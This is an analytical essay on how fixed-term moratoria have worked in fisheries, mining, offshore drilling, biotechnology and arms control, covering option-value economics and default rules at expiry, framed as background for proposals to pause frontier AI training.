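# What fixed-term moratoria accomplish: the record in resource and environmental law, and its bearing on proposals to pause AI training

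## What a fixed-term moratorium is and how to tell whether one worked

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional suspension of a specified activity. Governments, treaty bodies, companies and groups of scientists have adopted moratoria on fishing, whaling, mining, oil drilling, logging, genetically modified crops and some kinds of laboratory research. They usually did so because a depleted stock needed time to recover, or because nobody yet had the knowledge or the rules to manage the activity safely. A fixed-term moratorium has a stated end or review date. Some researchers and campaigners now propose one for frontier AI training, the computing runs that produce the most capable AI models of their time. Earlier moratoria are the closest available evidence of how such a pause might turn out.

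The word "moratorium" originally referred to debt. In Roman law it meant a delay of payment that the emperor granted by edict. In 1997, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper by the physician Robert Cook-Deegan for a US bioethics commission, noted that the Oxford English Dictionary still listed only the meaning related to debt.

### Bans, phase-outs, quotas and expiry dates

A moratorium stops an activity but leaves open whether it will eventually be allowed, whereas a ban is permanent because the people who enact it regard the activity as wrong or too dangerous to allow. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, the environmental lawyers Herzog and Parson (2016) place a moratorium between consent and prohibition, since it may end in a ban, a return to business, or a return under new controls.

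Politicians sometimes obscure this distinction on purpose. Cook-Deegan separates true pauses from "a ban I don't want to call a ban", and puts the US Congress's restrictions on funding for embryo and fetal research in the second group. Congress meant these restrictions to last, and they were temporary only because the laws that authorize and fund medical research are temporary. Herzog and Parson found that Congress had attached a version of the embryo restriction to every health appropriations bill from 1996 until the time they wrote.

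Susan Biniaz and Daniel Bodansky argue in *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* (Just Security, 2025) that people tend to remember moratoria as stricter than their terms. (Solar radiation management means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and much recent thinking about moratoria comes out of the debate over it.) Their example is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. People often call it a moratorium, but it only invites governments to consider guidance against climate-engineering projects.

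A phase-out reduces an activity in steps toward a permanent end. A quota lets the activity continue up to a limit, but a quota of zero can work as a moratorium, which is how the International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling.

Any law can have an expiry date, but a pause also needs a way to inform the decision that follows it. A draft US bill against human cloning, in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council, included both. Its prohibition would have expired after five years, and it called for a report from the National Bioethics Advisory Commission no later than four and a half years after enactment. Congress would then have had about six months to read the findings and decide whether to renew the prohibition. Without the report, the bill would still have been a fixed-term moratorium, but it would have given no reason to expect a better-informed decision at the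 end.

### Scope, actors and termination

According to Herzog and Parson, every moratorium must specify three things: its scope (which activities stop), its actors (who adopts it and who must obey it) and its termination condition (the date, event or decision that ends it). An offshore oil agreement between the United States and Mexico illustrates all three. In 2000 the two countries drew a boundary through a deep part of the Gulf of Mexico. Mexico's state oil company could not yet drill at such depths, and Mexico feared that American companies would drain shared reservoirs from the American side. The two governments therefore agreed to suspend drilling in a strip 1.4 nautical miles wide on each side of the line. They bound only themselves and set a term of ten years, which they later extended to 2014.

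A group that binds itself, as these governments did, often has little beyond persuasion to hold its members to the pause, while an outside authority can use law or money. Arms control relies heavily on self-restraint. Simon Cleobury's *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (RSIS, 2024) describes moratoria in that field as voluntary suspensions by individual states that are politically binding but revocable at any time, and that usually have no means of verification.

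The terms of a moratorium can set its end in four ways. The simplest is a date. The second is an outside event, as when President Clinton extended the US pause on nuclear tests until a test-ban treaty came into force. In November 2024, more than thirty years after the pause began, the treaty was still not in force. The third is a decision procedure, such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. The fourth is a combination of these, as with Antarctic mining, where a 1991 protocol provides for a review conference after fifty years.

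Commentators disagree about how precise the condition for lifting a moratorium should be. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental body, recommended a moratorium on large-scale solar geoengineering with no end date, to last until there was enough research to support an informed decision and an adequate framework to govern the projects. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defends this as about the best anyone could do, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what "enough" and "adequate" require or how long it will take to get there. Biniaz and Bodansky, in Just Security, worry that governments that all want good governance could still disagree about what it consists of, and that without a time limit the pause could last far longer than anyone intended. Josh Horton points out in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (2025) that conditions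 nobody can meet turn a moratorium into a ban.

Any end date may well be arbitrary, as Legal Planet argues, but anyone can check whether it has passed. If a moratorium instead lasts until there is "adequate governance", the decision to end it rests with whoever is willing to keep saying that governance is not yet adequate. People's views on how a pause should end also tend to follow their motives. Biniaz and Bodansky expect those who want an activity stopped for good to make the pause hard to unwind, and those who want room for research to ask for something light, such as a fixed term.

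### Three types of moratorium

Herzog and Parson found that before 2016 most scholarly work on moratoria described a single case, and no study drew on more than two. One of the few comparisons, *Moratoria in international politics* (Lieberman, Gray and Groom, 2011), examined the European Union's pause on genetically modified products and the whaling pause. Officially, both postponed a decision until scientists had done more research. The paper concluded that, in practice, European governments used theirs to ease a dispute with member states and the United States, while the whaling pause was a moral condemnation of killing whales.

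Herzog and Parson gathered twelve cases, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, and sorted them by purpose.

| Type | Cases that fit it cleanly | Cases that fit it partly |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-management | Recombinant DNA research; research on more transmissible flu viruses | Radioactive waste dumping at sea; whaling; human cloning; EU approvals of genetically modified crops |
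| Principled-conflict | Fetal research | Radioactive waste dumping at sea; whaling; human cloning; Antarctic mining |
| Bargaining | Antarctic territorial claims; US–Mexico drilling; nuclear testing; a class of trade complaints about intellectual property | Antarctic mining; EU approvals of genetically modified crops |

A risk-management moratorium suspends an activity that may do serious and poorly understood harm, so that people can study the risk and write controls. Its scope has to cover the dangerous activity but not the research needed to assess the danger. The condition for ending it has to be strict enough for outsiders to believe that the risk was properly assessed. Biologists managed this with recombinant DNA, the combining of genes from different species, when they paused certain experiments in 1974 until they agreed on safety rules at a conference the next year.

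A moratorium by flu researchers worked less well. In January 2012, thirty-nine of them announced a sixty-day pause on experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between mammals, and in March they extended it indefinitely. In February 2013 they announced that they would resume work in countries with approved guidelines. Most countries, including the United States, did not yet have them, and the risk assessment that the US National Institutes of Health had called for was unfinished. Critics thought the people who wanted to do the experiments had set the terms, and US funding agencies later imposed a broader moratorium.

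Principled-conflict moratoria arise where some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences. No single measure of success applies, because the pause is a partial win for one side and a partial loss for the other, and no risk assessment will change the minds of people who object on principle. Such a pause can usually offer only time. Fetal research, for example, became somewhat less divisive once scientists found sources of stem cells other than embryos. A pause can also work as a truce, which is how Herzog and Parson interpret the later drop in violence against genetically modified crops in Europe. They expect pure cases to be rare, because opponents who lack the votes for a ban have to recruit allies who worry about risk. The resulting coalition often sets up an expert body whose findings the members who object on principle do not intend to follow.

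In a bargaining moratorium, the parties know fairly well what they want, but some might be tempted to do something that would wreck the talks, such as draining a shared reservoir. The moratorium must cover those acts, be even-handed enough that everyone complies, and last long enough for the parties to reach a deal. The Gulf drilling pause met all these conditions. The two countries signed a fuller treaty on shared reservoirs in 2012, and the United States began issuing leases in the area in 2014. By contrast, World Trade Organization members had, by the end of 2015, repeatedly renewed a five-year hold on certain complaints under the 1994 intellectual property agreement without substantive discussion, which suits the majority, who disliked the complaints in the first place.

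Seven of the twelve cases fit a single type. The other five are mixed, and four of them (whaling, radioactive waste, Antarctic mining and genetically modified crops) come from environmental and resource policy. Mixed pauses are hard to judge because if some supporters wanted better data and others wanted the activity gone, the same outcome can satisfy one group and look like failure to the other.

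### Five tests

A single verdict that a moratorium "worked" is therefore not much use. It is better to ask five questions separately:

1. Did the activity stop?
2. Did the resource recover?
3. Did researchers produce the knowledge that the pause was meant to allow?
4. Did anyone build the institution that would manage the activity afterwards?
5. Did the final decision use what the first four had delivered?

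Not all five apply to every moratorium, since a pause on gene-splicing has no stock to restore. The last three also measure more than the effect of the moratorium itself. Herzog and Parson caution that a suspension provides only the time and the setting, and that the results depend mostly on the research, rule-writing or bargaining done during it.

Suppose a government closes a cod fishing ground for five years, when the stock is 20,000 tonnes. Ministers promise yearly surveys and a licensing board that will set catch limits before fishing resumes. The catch falls from 9,000 tonnes a year to about 200, most of it accidental, and after five years the stock has reached 45,000 tonnes. The surveys run on schedule, and biologists conclude that boats could take 6,000 tonnes a year without reducing the stock. But the ministry never appoints the board, and in the spring of an election year the minister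 reopens the ground with a limit of 12,000 tonnes.

This closure passes the first three tests but fails the last two, so its gain will not last. If the stock can replace only 6,000 tonnes a year, annual catches of 12,000 tonnes will use up the 25,000-tonne gain in a little over four years.

Even the first pass depends on which area one measures. Suppose forty of the boats spent the closure fishing a bank farther up the coast. Fishing would then have stopped on the closed ground but increased elsewhere. This is displacement, the movement of the suspended activity to a place, product or actor that the moratorium does not cover.

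### What would have happened anyway

The cod might have come back without the closure. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without a pause, so its effect is usually estimated by comparison. Suppose the bank up the coast stayed open, also began at 20,000 tonnes, and rose to 35,000 over the same five years because the water had turned colder. The closure would then account for perhaps 10,000 tonnes of the 25,000-tonne gain. If the forty displaced boats went to the open bank, they held its stock down, so even 10,000 overestimates the closure's effect.

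Real cases seldom offer such a good comparison. When the parties to the London Convention adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea in 1983, the United States complied fully. But it had stopped dumping in 1970, after deciding that the ocean was not its cheapest option, so its compliance is not evidence that the moratorium restrained it. The effect of unilateral moratoria on nuclear testing is harder to judge. Herzog and Parson credit them with mostly preventing tests, but also note that governments may have less need to test now that they can check their warheads by other means. The recombinant DNA pause is better evidence of restraint, because all the biologists observed it even though they had strong reasons to continue their work and some thought the pause unnecessary.

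The other obstacle is selection, because well-known moratoria are not a random sample of all moratoria. Herzog and Parson included only cases since about the middle of the twentieth century that had drawn significant American or international debate and had an adequate secondary literature. A pause that everyone accepted, and that ended on time with little argument, would probably not qualify. They also left out proposals that were never enacted, so their twelve cases cannot show how often a proposed moratorium is enacted. They suspected that selection had affected at least one of their own findings. Every party to their bargaining moratoria was a state, but they thought this might only reflect which acts of mutual restraint people call moratoria.

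Each pause examined from here on had a stated term or review date, a stated purpose and a documented outcome, which makes it possible to compare what its sponsors said they wanted with what they got. The sample is still skewed, because people mostly write up the pauses they fought over, so the success rate among these cases is not a reliable estimate of the next one's chances.

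## The argument for waiting, premise by premise

People who call for a risk-management moratorium usually argue that it is better to wait until they know more. Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate one by the French economist Claude Henry, worked out when that is true. Both considered whether to develop a tract of wild land when the development can't be undone and the land's value in its natural state is uncertain but will be better known later. Both papers found that an analyst who ignores the prospect of learning undervalues the wild land and leans toward developing it too soon.

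Cost-benefit analysts often replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and then compare averages, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted to having done so himself. This shortcut is harmless if the whole decision has to be made today. It leads to mistakes if part of the decision can wait, because a person who waits can learn whether the land is worth preserving before choosing whether to develop it.

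### A two-period example

Suppose an activity yields 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 15% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, starting it at any time causes a single irreversible loss of 100. Starting now yields 20, with an expected loss of 15, so it is worth 5. A regulator who waits one period and learns whether the activity is dangerous will start only if it is safe. That gives an 85% chance of a yield of 10, which is worth 8.5. If the regulator waits and learns nothing, starting late would yield 10 against the same expected loss of 15, so the regulator should never start, and waiting is worth 0.

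An analyst who compared averages would value starting now at 5 and not starting at 0, and so would recommend starting. But if people are sure to learn whether the activity is dangerous, waiting is worth 3.5 more than starting. Waiting avoids the expected loss of 15 but costs 10 in the first period and 1.5 in the second, which is the average income given up by not starting an activity found to be dangerous. This 3.5 is the option value of waiting, the expected gain from postponing an irreversible choice until people know more.

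Regulators can seldom be sure they will learn anything by waiting. If the chance of learning the truth is q, waiting is worth 8.5q, which exceeds 5 only when q is above about 59%.

Let V be the payoff from starting in the second period, which here is 10 if the activity is safe and −90 if it is not. A regulator who will know V before choosing can expect E[max(0, V)], which is 8.5. A regulator who knows only the average can expect max(0, E[V]), which is 0. The first figure can never be lower than the second, because a regulator can always ignore information. Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value. It is 8.5 here rather than 3.5 because it compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, and leaves out the option of starting now.

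Economists argued for years about what this quantity was. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, related it to the value of information. Fisher credits him with the now usual interpretation, that it is what the information is worth if nobody has yet taken the irreversible step. Fisher also showed that the formula matches one that financial economists use for a firm deciding whether to build a factory now or later. The firm's right to postpone and the information it will gain each have value only because the firm has the other.

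The result in this example depends heavily on the probability of harm, which nobody knows. If it is 10%, starting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth at most 9, so no research could justify the pause. If it is above 20%, starting now is worth less than nothing, and it is right to wait even if nobody learns anything. The chance of learning affects the decision only when the probability of harm is between about 11% and 20%. Two people could accept every step of the argument and still disagree about a pause because one puts that probability at 10% and the other at 20%.

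### Repairable harm and displaced activity

If harm lasts only as long as the activity does, the argument for waiting fails. Suppose a dangerous activity causes a loss of 50 in each period that it runs and none afterward. Starting now yields 2.5 on average in the first period and leaves the second-period choice unchanged, so waiting only gives up the 2.5, however good the research is.

Most harm falls between fully reversible and irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them. In the example, waiting is harder to justify if people could partly repair the loss. Displacement also makes waiting harder to justify. If a tenth of the activity moves abroad during the pause and causes a tenth of the damage there,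 the country that paused still suffers that damage but earns nothing from the activity that moved.

| Share of the loss that people could repair, or that displaced activity causes anyway | Chance of learning needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 94% |
| More than 23% | Waiting does not pay even if learning is certain |

The displacement figures assume that damage grows in proportion to the activity. They are calculated from the perspective of the country that pauses, so they exclude the profits that others earn abroad. Including those profits would return the threshold to 59%, but the potential gain from the pause would be smaller because it would cover less of the activity.

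The usual reply to the objection that nature recovers is that nobody knows in advance how much it will recover. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, gave the example of lakes polluted with nutrients. After a town diverts its sewage, the algae decline along a different path from the one they grew along, because nutrients that have sunk to the bottom keep recycling. The trout may return after many years if the town acts early, but if it acts late, another species may have replaced them for good. A town that stops polluting can start again if it learns that the lake was in no danger, but one that keeps polluting may learn too late that it should have stopped.

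Preventive measures can also be irreversible. If a treatment plant proves unnecessary, the money spent on it can't be recovered. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives climate policy as a case with irreversible costs on both sides, since spending on emission cuts is hard to recover and so is a cooler climate. It also describes a case in which the option value of waiting counted against protecting the environment, a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To agree to the cleanup now rather than take another year to learn whether it was worthwhile, respondents wanted a discount of more than 75% on what they would otherwise have paid.

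### What the research has to deliver

Delay has no benefit if it cannot reduce the uncertainty, as the OECD stresses. In the original model, knowledge arrives on its own with time. Fisher and Hanemann conceded in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that this was unrealistic, because someone usually has to pay for the research, which may cost more than it is worth. In the example, even a study certain to find the truth would be worth at most 3.5.

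Real studies seldom settle a question completely. If the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the activity is dangerous, then waiting for it and acting on its result is worth 4.1, which is less than the 5 from starting now. The study has to be right about 84% of the time before pausing is the better choice. Most of the problem comes from false reassurance, because the regulator loses 90 each time the study wrongly clears a dangerous activity. A pause that yields somewhat better evidence may therefore not be worthwhile, even if the researchers do what they promised. A longer pause might produce a better study, but the losses from waiting would also be larger.

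The findings must also be able to change the decision. If opponents would block the activity even after a favorable result, waiting is worth 0, and if ministers would start it even after an unfavorable one, waiting is worth −5. A moratorium that depends on one of the mixed coalitions Herzog and Parson described may therefore have no option value, whatever else it achieves.

### Learning by doing

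Sometimes people can learn about an activity only by carrying it out. The economist A. Myrick Freeman and, independently, J. R. Miller and F. Lad raised this objection to waiting in 1984. In their 1985 reply, Fisher and Hanemann called the problem "dependent learning" and agreed that it strengthens the case for some development. Their example was oil off the coast of California, where a company must drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil to sell.

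They thought such cases were unusual, because disputes over development mostly concern what it would destroy, and biologists can test whether a forest plant has medicinal uses without clearing the forest. They offered this as a belief and did not count cases. It seems right for a forest, which can be studied while it stands, but less convincing where the danger comes from a machine or process that nobody has yet run at full scale.

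Even then, the objection may justify only a small trial. Suppose a pilot project at a tenth of full scale would reveal the truth and do a tenth of the damage. It earns 1, carries an expected loss of 1.5, and leads to a second-period choice worth 8.5, for a total of 8. That is better than starting in full, which is worth 5, and far better than a complete pause that yields no information. But if even the smallest trial could trigger the whole loss, the pilot is worth −5.5. A test trawl can catch only a limited number of fish, whereas a single escaped flu virus could start an epidemic. Herzog and Parson's advice to leave risk research outside the scope of a moratorium is therefore safer for trawling than for research on flu viruses.

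### The cost of delay

If the activity is safe, a one-period pause loses 10. If the first period were worth 13.5 or more, waiting would not be worthwhile even if learning were certain. This loss varies widely between activities. Unmined ore is still there next year, so a mining pause mostly postpones income, though investors and workers may not be able to wait. Delaying a vaccine by a year leads to deaths that later production cannot reverse.

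Few measurements of option value exist to set against these costs. The OECD cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much weight to give to benefits for the rest of the world. An analysis from 2000 suggested that postponing the introduction of genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive option value. These examples are too few to support a general rule about how long a pause can last and still be worth its cost.

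The theory also has limits when people can choose how much of an activity to allow, not just whether to allow it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for holding back still applies more widely than economists had recognized. But it fails for people who are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### The rush before a closure

Governments usually announce a pause before it begins, which gives people a reason to act before it starts. American landowners have cut down trees to keep protected woodpeckers from settling on their property, because the birds' arrival would have restricted how they could use the land.

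The best-measured case at sea is Kiribati's Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California, which was closed to commercial fishing on January 1, 2015. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite tracking to compare fishing there with fishing around Kiribati's other two island groups, 500 to 1,000 kilometers away. Fishing in the two areas followed almost the same trend until August 2013. The earliest online mention of a full closure that the researchers found dates from September 2013. From then until the closure, fishing in the protected area rose by 130% relative to the comparison area, and after the closure it fell almost to zero. The extra fishing equaled the fishing that the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

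A rush of that size would cancel three-quarters of a two-year pause. If it pushed a stock so low that it could not recover, announcing the pause would have caused the loss that the pause was meant to avoid. But the Phoenix Islands closure had no end date, and crews that expect to return in two years have less reason to hurry.

Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018) dispute this finding in *Unraveling the blue paradox*. They attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, which they say increased fishing across several countries' waters and the high seas. McDermott and colleagues had got the same result after allowing for sea-surface temperature, and their comparison area showed no similar surge. That is evidence against a uniform rise across the region, but the tuna could still have moved toward the Phoenix Islands, which lie between the two comparison groups.

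In the Atlantic, the same kind of check left no sign of an effect. Tuna boats appeared in the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts Marine National Monument in the two months between its announcement in 2016 and its closure, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* found that fishing had risen just as much outside the boundary, apparently because conditions in the area were good that autumn.

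Evidence from the wildlife trade is also mixed. *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals* (Clark, 2022) reports on a study by the economist Hugo Mialon and colleagues of 41 mammal and 20 reptile species whose international trade was banned under the CITES treaty between 1979 and 2018. Legal trade in the reptiles jumped before the bans, but trade in the mammals did not. The bans were associated with a fall of up to 17% in the probability that a mammal species was endangered or worse, but a rise of up to 42.6% for reptiles. Mialon suggests that the rush before the bans may explain the difference, since many of the reptiles are easier to catch and ship. A seminar abstract posted by EPIC, an institute at the University of Chicago, describes later work that found little sign of extra trade before the bans. The abstract attributes the earlier result to a failure to account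 for countries joining the treaty over time.

The danger of a rush is therefore plausible but not well established. McDermott and colleagues recommend a short gap between announcement and closure. This is an easy precaution, but it leaves less time for the hearings and scientific studies that usually come first.

### The precautionary principle

Diplomats and lawyers more often defend a pause by citing the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The OECD presents quasi-option value as a more formal version of the same idea.

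The Rio wording and the economic argument overlap less than this suggests. The Rio wording mentions irreversible harm and uncertainty but not learning, so a government can invoke it for a measure it never intends to revisit. The economic argument supports a delay only while there is something to find out. It also needs a probability, such as the 15% in the example, whereas governments often turn to precaution because nobody can supply one. The OECD replies that waiting may also help to reveal the probabilities, but this is true only if someone is studying them.

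World Trade Organization law comes closer to the economists' version. Under Article 5.7 of its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a member may adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The member must then seek the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". The agreement does not set a fixed period, and in 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the length depends on the circumstances, including how hard the information is to obtain. The dispute concerned Japan's rule that exporters test pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit. Japan lost because it had not looked for the information it needed and had not reviewed the rule in time. The agreement does not apply to whaling, mining or logging, and most moratoria on those activities carry no comparable duty unless their sponsors include one.

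## How long the pause lasts and what happens on its last day

Sponsors who want a moratorium to end in a review have to choose a date for the review. If the aim is to let a fish stock recover, the moratorium has to last at least the years the fish need to mature and spawn. If the aim is to learn more, the review can be scheduled to follow a study, as it was in the American cloning bill.

The length of many moratoria depends less on the problem they address than on how they were adopted. Congress restricted offshore oil leasing one year at a time because it wrote the restrictions into annual spending laws. Round numbers are often a sign of bargaining. The United States and Mexico settled on ten years for their drilling pause in the Gulf of Mexico. Herzog and Parson describe how, after the United States suggested international rule of Antarctica in 1948, Chile proposed freezing territorial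 claims there for five to ten years.

Elections also affect how long a pause lasts, because a politician can choose an end date that leaves the decision to a successor. In 1998 President Clinton extended a ban on offshore leasing to 2012, more than a decade after he had to leave office. In 2010 President Obama closed Alaska's Bristol Bay to leasing until June 30, 2017, five months after the end of the last term he could serve. The Bristol Bay date may simply follow the leasing schedule. *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty, 2011) notes that the government expected a five-year leasing plan to end in 2017.

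### The default rule

If nobody acts by the end date, the pause either lapses or continues, depending on its default rule. This rule usually matters more than the number of years, because it determines which side has to assemble a majority.

Suppose ten governments have paused an activity for five years and need seven votes to take any decision. When the term ends, five want to keep the pause and five want to end it. Each side is two votes short, so the pause ends if it needs a vote to renew it and continues if it needs a vote to lift it. A fifteen-year term would only have postponed the same result.

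The default applies whenever neither side can reach the threshold. In this example, that means any split with four, five or six supporters. If the rules required unanimity, it would mean any split with one to nine supporters. Lifting the suspension of commercial whaling also requires a high threshold, a three-quarters vote. With a simple majority and an odd number of voters, one side always has enough votes, so the default matters only if some voters stay away or no vote is held.

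Often, though, the vote never takes place. Legislatures run out of time, and a minister who would rather not choose can keep an item off the agenda. Such delays help the pause's opponents if it lapses by default and its supporters if it continues by default.

### Antarctica's mining ban does not expire in 2048

The governments that wrote the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left out mining, which they considered controversial and premature. By the 1970s companies were interested in the continent's oil and minerals but reluctant to invest without legal rules. In 1976, according to Herzog and Parson, the treaty governments agreed to negotiate a minerals treaty and to refrain voluntarily from exploration and extraction in the meantime. They put this into a recommendation at their 1977 meeting. The pause had no fixed end date and was to last as long as the talks.

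The pause gave diplomats twelve years to write rules for mining, and in 1988 the parties unanimously adopted a convention. It would have allowed a mine only outside protected areas, after a strict environmental assessment, and if governments agreed by consensus that the project would do no significant harm. By then environmental groups were campaigning to make Antarctica a "world park" with no mining at all. Australia and France also came to prefer no mining, and in 1989 they announced that they would not ratify the convention, which could not enter into force without them.

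Many opponents of the convention then pressed for a permanent ban. The US executive branch wanted to keep the option of mining later, even though Congress had barred American firms from mining there. In October 1991 the parties signed a compromise in Madrid, the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991). It entered into force on January 14, 1998.

The Protocol's prohibition on mineral activity has no end date, although commentators often describe it as a fifty-year ban and Herzog and Parson call it a fifty-year moratorium. Article 7 reads in full, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The fifty years appear in Article 25, which deals with amendments. They run from the Protocol's entry into force and end in January 2048. Nothing happens automatically on that day, but from then on any consultative party,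 meaning a country with a say in decisions at the treaty's meetings, may ask for a conference to review the Protocol. If none asks, the prohibition continues.

Before 2048, only a unanimous decision of the consultative parties can remove the ban, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). A review conference would offer another route, but a hard one:

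1. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties. That majority must include three-quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
2. The amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including all of the original 26.
3. An amendment that lifts the mining ban must contain a binding legal regime for deciding whether, and on what conditions, mining would be acceptable. That regime must protect the positions on territorial claims that *The Antarctic Treaty* froze in 1959.

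Any one of the 26 can therefore keep an amendment from taking effect. At the request of the United States, however, the negotiators let parties withdraw from the Protocol if a conference adopts an amendment on mining and it has not entered into force three years later. Any party may then give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect two years after that.

The three-year wait for this exit starts when the amendment is adopted, so a country that wants to mine must first persuade at least 19 others to support it, or 20 if it is not itself one of the 26. Herzog and Parson overlook this requirement when they describe the exit as open to any state that proposes a mining regime. Even if a conference adopted an amendment in January 2048, no country could leave by this route before early 2053.

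The right to withdraw weakens the position of a country that wants to hold out alone. Otherwise, one refusal to ratify could preserve the ban forever. But if a country blocks an amendment that most others want, some of them may leave, which would also free them from the Protocol's other environmental rules. The holdout might then do better to ratify a strict mining regime.

In 2016 the treaty parties noted that many people wrongly believed the mining ban would expire in 2048, and passed a resolution reaffirming it. Governments repeated the correction in the non-binding Helsinki Declaration of 2023, though Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* cautions that the ban is not immune to pressure. The mistake matters because it implies that supporters will need votes to renew the ban in 2048, when in fact the countries that want to mine need votes to lift it.

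The Antarctic mining ban has not yet faced a serious test. The continent's minerals remain largely unexplored, so the absence of mines is weak evidence that the ban deters mining. Herzog and Parson doubt that even a stricter version would survive the discovery of a very valuable deposit.

### The Western Gap

The drilling pause between the United States and Mexico had the opposite default. It would have lapsed after ten years if the two governments had done nothing, and each could then have licensed drilling up to the boundary.

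The pause covered part of the Western Gap, an area of deep seabed more than 200 nautical miles from both the US and Mexican coasts, which a 1978 boundary treaty had left undivided. In 1997 the US government held back 336 blocks from its lease sales while it negotiated with Mexico. The treaty of June 2000 divided the Gap and created the no-drilling buffer, which ran for 135 miles along both sides of the new boundary. According to *Treaties*, a chronology by the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the American half of the buffer contained 158,584 acres, about a tenth of the 1.5 million acres that the United States received.

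Neither country lost much by waiting. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Gulf of Mexico western gap division agreed, exploration pending* reports that when Mexico's energy secretary announced the treaty, he said that oil was probably there but that Mexico had more economical deposits on land and in shallow water. The United States temporarily gave up a tenth of its share. In return, Mexico ratified the boundary, which American companies needed before they could develop the rest.

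A lapse would have hurt Mexico more, since American companies could already drill that deep and, under the rule of capture, would have owned whatever they pumped from a shared reservoir.

The ten-year pause was due to end in January 2011. In June 2010, while still negotiating over shared reservoirs, the governments exchanged diplomatic notes that extended it to January 17, 2014. They signed an agreement in February 2012, and the Mexican Senate approved it in April. The US Congress did not approve it until December 2013, and President Obama signed the approval 22 days before the pause was due to end. On the last day, the governments exchanged notes again and extended the pause to July 17, or to the day the agreement took effect if that came sooner. The agreement took effect on July 18, one day after the pause ended.

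Those rules allow companies on both sides of the line to develop a shared reservoir as a single unit instead of racing each other to empty it. They also provide for joint inspections and let either country temporarily shut down the other's operations if there is a significant threat to life or property. The Department of the Interior said it might offer the American half of the buffer for lease from August 2014.

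The pause met its purpose largely because the purpose was limited. The negotiators needed to produce one agreement, and the two governments writing it were the only ones that had to refrain from drilling. They could extend the pause by exchanging notes, without a new vote in either legislature, so its automatic expiry did little harm while both wanted the talks to succeed. The deadline may also have led Congress to approve the agreement sooner, although the timing could be a coincidence, since the approval was part of a large budget act.

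Nobody knows how much oil the pause saved for Mexico. The treaty mentions only the possible existence of reservoirs that cross the boundary, so there may have been no oil for the buffer to protect. The case is better evidence that a pause can keep a negotiation going than that it can protect a resource.

### A quarter-century of one-year pauses

The US Congress also used a moratorium that would lapse unless renewed, but its term was one year. In the spending law for fiscal year 1982, Congress forbade the Interior Department to spend money on leasing certain areas of the seabed for oil and gas. This kind of condition, called a rider, expires when the fiscal year ends on September 30. Congress enacted these riders for 27 fiscal years in a row, through 2008.

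Supporters therefore had to win 26 renewals. These were not independent, since many of the same members of Congress voted each year. If they had been, and each had a 95% chance of passing, the chance of winning all 26 would have been only about one in four. The riders were also attached to bills that funded a whole government department, so an opponent had to get the rider struck out or vote against the entire bill. As long as the bill's drafters kept including the rider, in practice the pause continued by default.

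The closed area changed much more than the long run of renewals suggests. Hagerty quotes government figures of 54 million acres in 1984, 8 million from 1986 to 1988, and 84 million in 1990. In 2003 Congress removed the North Aleutian Basin, off Alaska, from the closed area at the request of the state's own delegation. The Interior Department plans lease sales in five-year programs, and neither it nor the companies could tell which areas would stay open for a full program. Some companies that already held leases in closed areas sued to make the government buy them back.

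In June 1990, President George H. W. Bush added a second barrier. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act allows the president to withdraw unleased areas from sale, and Bush withdrew those already under the riders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offshore Oil and Gas Development* (2026). In 1998, President Clinton extended the withdrawal until 2012. It would therefore continue by default until then, but a president could end it sooner with a signature.

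On July 14, 2008, during a summer of record oil prices, President George W. Bush lifted the executive ban on offshore drilling. Congress then left its own ban, a spending-law rider, out of the temporary spending law for the next fiscal year, and the last rider expired on September 30. Hagerty connects the lapse with that year's economic turmoil and with claims that other countries were getting ahead in developing their offshore oil. Both bans ended within twelve weeks, and ending them did not require a new law to open the coasts.

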